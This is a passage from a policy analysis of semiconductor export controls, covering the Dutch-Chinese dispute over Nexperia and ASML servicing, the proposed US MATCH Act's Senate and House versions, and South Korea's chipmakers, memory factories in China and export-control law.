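The Netherlands also has recent experience of Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, citing concerns about how its owner was running it. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China, and carmakers around the world faced shortages of cheap, simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order that November. The dispute showed how quickly China could hurt European industry without using advanced technology,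 although it did not involve ASML or chipmaking tools.

China has since issued a decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach, according to *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (Sjoerdsma, 2026). Beijing has announced that it will list foreign organisations and individuals who help carry out such laws. ASML could thus face American penalties for servicing a Chinese factory and Chinese penalties for refusing. A Dutch restriction might put the company at less risk than an American one, because the decree targets laws that apply beyond a country's borders, but the Dutch government would not count on that after Nexperia.

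Defenders of servicing also argue that engineers on site can see what a factory is doing, so withdrawing them would leave Western governments with less information. This is partly right, particularly if a machine has moved to a different plant or is printing finer features than its buyer declared. But the same engineers adjust the production process and fix faults, so one who learns that a factory is making advanced chips has probably helped it to make them. The information is also useful only if the company passes it on and a government acts on it.

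### What the MATCH Act would do

The bill began as two texts that differ a good deal. The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) came from two Republicans and two Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. In the House, Representative Baumgartner offered a rewritten version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

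| | Senate text | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days after the bill becomes law | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Tools covered at a minimum | All immersion DUV machines, several types of etching and deposition tool, and everything already under countrywide licensing | Categories from the US control list, plus tools and parts that already face a presumption of refusal |
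| Chinese companies | Names Huawei and Hua Hong, and covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC through an earlier law | Names none, but refers to the same earlier law |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Under both texts, US officials first list chokepoint tools and the factories in China that make advanced chips. They then ask allied governments to adopt countrywide controls on the tools and to block nearly all supplies to the factories. If an ally has not done so by the deadline, the Commerce Department must apply American rules to that country's exports. It may lift those rules once the ally adopts equivalent controls, but must restore them if the ally later weakens its controls.

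The legal basis for US controls is very broad, because a foreign tool can be covered if it contains any American content or a single chip made with US technology.

The Senate text counts a tool as a chokepoint if China and the other countries of concern cannot make enough of it to meet 75 per cent of their current demand, or cannot make it well enough that a leading chipmaker elsewhere would be indifferent between the Chinese tool and the market leader's. This test is close to Miller's 2023 argument about which tools China can replace. Immersion lithography is old, but China still cannot replace it, so his argument gives less reason not to restrict it than its age suggests. A countrywide ban on immersion machines would still be the kind of major expansion of controls he advised against in 2023.

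The House text is more lenient towards the allies on timing, but not in every respect. Its operative clause on servicing requires only a licence, though a later clause makes officials certify every year that they review servicing applications by the same standard as sales applications, a presumption of refusal. Both texts exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China from the countrywide controls.

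The Senate text could recreate the problem it is meant to solve. It requires the Commerce Department to restrict American tools by day 150, whatever the allies do, and its waiver extends only the allies' deadline. American companies could therefore lose their Chinese orders up to 90 days before Dutch and Japanese companies do. The House version forbids officials from using the waiver in ways that harm American companies' technology leadership. Under either version, Chinese factories would have months of warning in which to buy more tools.

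The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, shows that supporters planned in July to attach it to the annual defence bill in the Senate. The defence bill is attractive because Congress passes one every year. In November Stanciuc reported that the MATCH Act had gained support in Washington after spying allegations involving the chip designer Nvidia, although those allegations did not concern chipmaking tools.

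The MATCH Act was still a proposal on 5 December 2026, when The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Rob Jetten would appeal directly to Congress. If lawmakers do not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Compelling allies or persuading them

Supporters of compelling allies to match American controls start from the gap between American and allied rules. In the sponsors' announcement, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, published by Senate Democrats, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts complained that Beijing easily gets around restrictions on individual companies by using front companies, and that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their allied competitors. The first complaint is a good argument for countrywide controls,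 because a front company in China couldn't buy the tool either. The second explains why American toolmakers might prefer a law that also binds their competitors.

A fixed deadline would also make it harder for allies to wait, as the Dutch government did with the older immersion models. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that an administration can currently change these controls as it likes, whereas a law would make them "almost immutable". This is less true of the House text, which expires after five years. But either version would make it harder for a president to trade the controls away in talks with Beijing, and an ally that imposed its own controls could be more confident that Washington would keep the American ones in place.

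Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands broadly shares its partners' security concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but he objects to another country making the rules. Dutch ministers raised this objection in Washington during a visit by the king and queen, and a Dutch minister raised it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in June, according to Sterling and Alper in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*.

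Dutch criticism hardened in the autumn, when the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma told MPs on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill might leave ASML unable to do any business in China. A week later, the Dutch parliament warned Congress in a letter that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

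ASML makes a similar argument. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. The House Select Committee on the CCP had already rejected this reasoning. China has put about $100 billion into its chip industry through three rounds of a state investment fund, and the committee doubts that Chinese toolmakers could usefully absorb much more money.

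However, Chinese toolmakers may lack customers rather than money. They need customers to achieve the reliability that Miller stressed in 2023, and a Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to put up with an unreliable domestic machine. A ban would give chipmakers a reason to do so. Dassen is therefore probably right that a ban would help Chinese toolmakers improve, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. The ban could still hurt China more through lost production than it helped by giving its toolmakers practice.

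The American advocates still see a role for persuasion. AEI describes extending US rules to Dutch machines as a last resort and expects "deep diplomatic friction" from tighter controls. The Senate text treats a diplomatic agreement, including positive incentives, as the best and most sustainable way to align controls. But it commits no money or market access to this, and calls for officials only to assess what incentives might work.

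The House committee's report has a more concrete offer. It suggests tariffs on Chinese chipmaking tools, with an exemption for allied ones, and a rule barring factories anywhere that use American or allied tools from also using Chinese ones. Dutch and Japanese companies would then gain some protection from Chinese competition outside China in return for the sales they gave up inside it. It is hard to say whether that would be enough. Chinese toolmakers held only 3.2 per cent of the world market in 2023, mostly outside lithography, so for now ASML would give up billions of dollars in sales and gain little from the protection.

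## Where does South Korea fit?

South Korea has some toolmakers, but its two main chip companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, mainly buy chipmaking tools, which they use to make memory, partly in large factories in China. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers lose sales when their own governments restrict a tool, but Samsung and SK Hynix risk losing the use of factories they have already paid for when any government restricts tools for China.

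The two companies put more than $20 billion into plants in Dalian and Xi'an in 2020 and 2021, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025). In 2022 roughly 60 per cent of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China, though these customers include companies such as Apple that assemble products there. Triolo (2024) judged that the American controls had arguably put some of the heaviest pressure on South Korea and the two companies.

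### The permissions that keep the factories running

The October 2022 thresholds for advanced memory applied to every factory in China, including foreign-owned ones. Wonho Yeon writes in the South Korean chapter of *The Post-October 7 World* (Allen, 2023) that US officials feared this would immediately disrupt the world's chip supply. They therefore let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC keep using American tools and technicians in China for a year. Washington later extended this permission, then shortened it, as Nam (2026) recounts in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*.

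| Period | US terms for the Korean factories |
|---|---|
| From October 2022 | One-year exemption |
| 2023 to the end of 2025 | "Validated end-user" status, a standing approval to receive specified goods without a licence for each shipment |
| 2026 | Annual licences with limits on quantity, and no tools for upgrading technology or adding capacity |
| 2027 | Still under negotiation in November 2026 |

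Under the ban on upgrades, a NAND plant can keep running for years, but it becomes less and less competitive as rivals stack more layers of memory cells on each wafer. Other things being equal, a plant stuck at 128 layers gets about half as much storage from a wafer as a rival at 256 layers, while its building and staff cost much the same. Yeon warned in 2023 that in the worst case the Korean factories would have to leave China within three to five years, when their equipment needed upgrading.

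So far Samsung and SK Hynix are staying in China. Both are spending more on equipment at their NAND plants there through 2027 and upgrading existing lines, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). Samsung said it was modernising in close cooperation with Washington, according to a Reuters report that the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ (2026) relayed. It is unclear how this fits with licences that exclude upgrades. The companies may be using tools from outside the United States, and it can be hard to tell an upgrade from a replacement, since a new machine usually does more than the worn-out one.

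SK Hynix ran into this problem at its NAND plant in Dalian. It wanted to install American tools in an empty cleanroom there, which Washington saw as a possible expansion or upgrade. The company planned to use the extra revenue to help its US subsidiary, Solidigm, build two NAND factories in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion.

Solidigm executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, according to a Reuters report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) relayed. But in late October Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, said Washington did not want more American tools going to China for upgrades or extra capacity. His department had not formally refused the licence. SK Hynix also needed a Treasury waiver from limits on investment in China, and the Treasury was waiting to see what the Commerce Department would do.

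In early December, Solidigm gave up its option to lease the land in Marcy, according to *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Solidigm said it was still considering sites around the world. Days later, *Trump’s 300% tariff threat piles pressure on Samsung, SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reported that President Trump had renewed his threat of tariffs of up to 300 per cent on companies that do not build factories in the United States.

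SK Hynix faced a penalty for not building in America while it waited for a licence that it said would help pay for building there. But the company had an interest in linking the licence to its American investment. Memory makers were extremely profitable in 2026, so it may have had other ways to raise the money.

The uncertainty could also help Chinese toolmakers find customers. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly began testing etching machines from the Chinese company AMEC in about 2024 for possible use in their Chinese factories, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools* (Wang, 2026). The tests may not lead to large orders, but Chinese toolmakers could learn more from Samsung than from most other customers.

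### The Micron case

When China restricted the American memory company Micron in 2023, Washington did not want South Korean companies to take its sales. Fortune reported in *China says U.S. chipmaker Micron’s products pose ‘significant security risks’* (2023) that China announced on 21 May that it had found "relatively serious" cybersecurity risks in Micron's products. China told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Many observers saw this as retaliation for the American export controls. Butts reported in *Micron gauges the damage after China’s sales ban* that analysts expected Chinese customers to turn to Samsung and SK Hynix instead.

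The White House had already asked Seoul to urge its chipmakers not to fill any gap a ban created, according to a Financial Times report cited in BusinessWorld's *China’s Micron ban highlights chipmakers’ dilemma as Sino-U.S. tensions grow*. Fortune (2023) reported that after the ban, two senior House Republicans, Michael McCaul and Mike Gallagher, pressed the Commerce Department to ensure that Japanese and South Korean companies did not take advantage of it. An analyst at the brokerage Meritz told BusinessWorld that Korean chipmakers were "stuck in the middle and being bothered by all sides".

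One interpretation, from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, was that Beijing wanted to divide Washington and Seoul. Chinese memory makers could not replace all of Micron's sales, so the ban offered Samsung and SK Hynix business that Washington wanted them to refuse.

Miller gave more weight to China's industrial policy. He told Noahpinion that the United States understandably wanted China to keep buying American chips, partly because money spent on them would not fund Chinese research. But he thought people should assume that China would buy fewer foreign chips over time, because its leaders had long wanted this. He did not say whether Korean companies should take Micron's orders.

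Miller's reasoning gives some support to letting the Korean companies take the orders. Money that China pays to Samsung does not fund Chinese research, and if the Korean companies had refused, some of the orders would have gone to Chinese memory makers. The argument for refusing is that if other suppliers always replace the lost supply, China can punish one foreign supplier after another with little harm to itself. That argument is stronger if Beijing uses bans mainly to coerce other governments. If it mainly wants to replace foreign chips, as Miller believed, refusing the orders would speed up the replacement.

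### High-bandwidth memory

South Korean companies hold a chokepoint of their own in high-bandwidth memory. An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory eases this problem by stacking DRAM chips and connecting them vertically. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market, and in 2024 Huawei was getting its supply from them, most notably Samsung, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

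In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory to any customer in China and to Chinese-owned customers elsewhere. Sellers can apply for a licence, but officials refuse by default. The rule covers memory stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A typical HBM3 stack has nearly 7, since it carries about 819 gigabytes per second and occupies roughly 120 square millimetres.

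A rule that bound only Micron would have done little, because Huawei could have kept buying memory from Samsung. The Commerce Department therefore used the foreign direct product rule to cover memory made in South Korea. It also applied the rule to South Korean chipmaking tools, while largely exempting Dutch and Japanese ones, because it found that Seoul had no "equivalent controls", according to CSIS. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* notes that South Korea could escape the licence requirements by adopting such controls.

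The restriction probably cost the Korean companies less in 2026 than it would have in a weaker market. Miller said in July that high-bandwidth memory was already flowing disproportionately to the United States, where companies were building the most AI data centres (Kim 2026, *Interview with Chris Miller*). Samsung and SK Hynix could therefore sell other customers the memory they could not sell to Huawei.

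### What South Korean law can restrict

South Korea's export control law explains part of the gap with Japan and the Netherlands. Until August 2024, the Foreign Trade Act let the trade ministry require licences only for goods on lists agreed by consensus in the four international control groups, including Wassenaar. An amendment then added goods covered by "the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". CSIS concludes that Seoul may now be able to match controls adopted by a smaller group of countries, such as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. By March 2025, South Korea had not used this power for advanced chip technology.

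The ministry's other powers are narrower:

- Its list of blocked people and companies follows United Nations sanctions, so it cannot simply copy Washington's list of Chinese chipmakers.
- Its "catch-all" controls on unlisted goods apply only to weapons of mass destruction.
- It can restrict services for the same purpose, which would not normally cover repairs to a chipmaking tool.

A separate law protects 76 "national core technologies". Companies need the ministry's approval to export one, and the ministry reviews foreign investment in any company that holds one. The law gives Seoul a strong way to keep Korean know-how from competitors, which is a different aim from limiting China's military use of AI. Theft is a problem for the industry. In September 2024 police arrested two former Samsung employees on suspicion of trying to steal trade secrets, reportedly worth $3.2 billion, for a Chinese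 chipmaker.

South Korea's position depends on politics as well as law. CSIS attributes Seoul's caution to its dependence on exports and its fear of Chinese retaliation. That caution has limits, since South Korea joined the sanctions on Russia in 2022 after staying out of them in 2014.

### Miller's advice to Seoul

In July 2026 Miller told the newspaper Kyunghyang that South Korea should do more to stop export control violations. He thought it particularly important that the country not supply China with components or materials for chipmaking tools, because these help China's leading memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, produce more and better chips, Kim reports. He also worried that when memory prices next fall, CXMT could keep investing with state support, while companies that answer to shareholders might have to cut back.

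South Korean suppliers of parts and materials would bear most of the cost of following this advice. Samsung and SK Hynix would benefit from weaker Chinese rivals, unless Beijing retaliated against their factories. Seoul might also need partners to act, because the 2024 amendment refers to multilateral cooperation and may not support a restriction South Korea adopts alone.

In the 2026 interview, Miller also said that to keep their lead, the companies would need to innovate beyond high-bandwidth memory, including in memory suited to running trained AI models, according to Kim. In 2023 he told Rim, in *Chip wars*, that chipmakers had to keep some investment in China because Beijing demanded it in return for access to the Chinese market. But he said they should realise that China's government wanted to replace them eventually, perhaps quite soon in NAND. Their only lasting strategy, he said,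 was to stay ahead technologically, and most would want to keep their most advanced work at home.

Miller thought Korean companies were already limiting high-tech production in China. The recent upgrades there suggest he was only partly right, although a company can modernise a NAND plant in China and still keep its best technology in South Korea. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the annual licences or the Dalian dispute.

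In a June 2024 interview, Asia Economy's *[Interview] 'Chip War' Chris Miller*, Miller called the Korean factories in China "certainly a difficult issue". But he added that South Korea was in its own chip war with China, and asked what would have happened if American controls had not restricted YMTC's purchases of tools. YMTC competes directly with Samsung and SK Hynix, so the controls that burden their Chinese plants also hold back one of their most dangerous rivals.

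### Who should bear the cost?

Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington risks imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs to get chip factories in America and tight controls on China. Global Times used the Dalian dispute to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Lee acknowledges Beijing's interest in dividing the allies but thinks the complaint deserves an answer.

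Park argues that Washington should offset the uneven costs because it needs the allies that make memory and chipmaking tools, and their companies remain closely tied to Chinese markets. Park also thinks that mixed signals make American policy less credible, and cites reported disagreements within the Trump administration over whether Nvidia should keep selling AI chips such as the H20 to China. Washington can't easily ask Samsung to give up memory sales to Huawei while it debates whether an American company may sell processors to Chinese customers.

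South Korea has already received some compensation. Miller told Asia Economy that Samsung and SK Hynix would both benefit from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. But companies that take the subsidies also face limits on expanding advanced production in China for ten years. The controls on YMTC may be worth more to the two companies than any subsidy, though nobody can say how much. They don't help Korean suppliers that lose their Chinese customers.

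Longer licences for maintaining the existing factories would be an easy first step, because they would let the companies plan beyond a single year without allowing them to expand. Miller has not gone as far as Park in calling for compensation, but he shares some of the concern. He told Kyunghyang that the Trump administration had struggled to work with countries it ought to treat as partners, and that it should view South Korea, Japan and Taiwan very differently from China.
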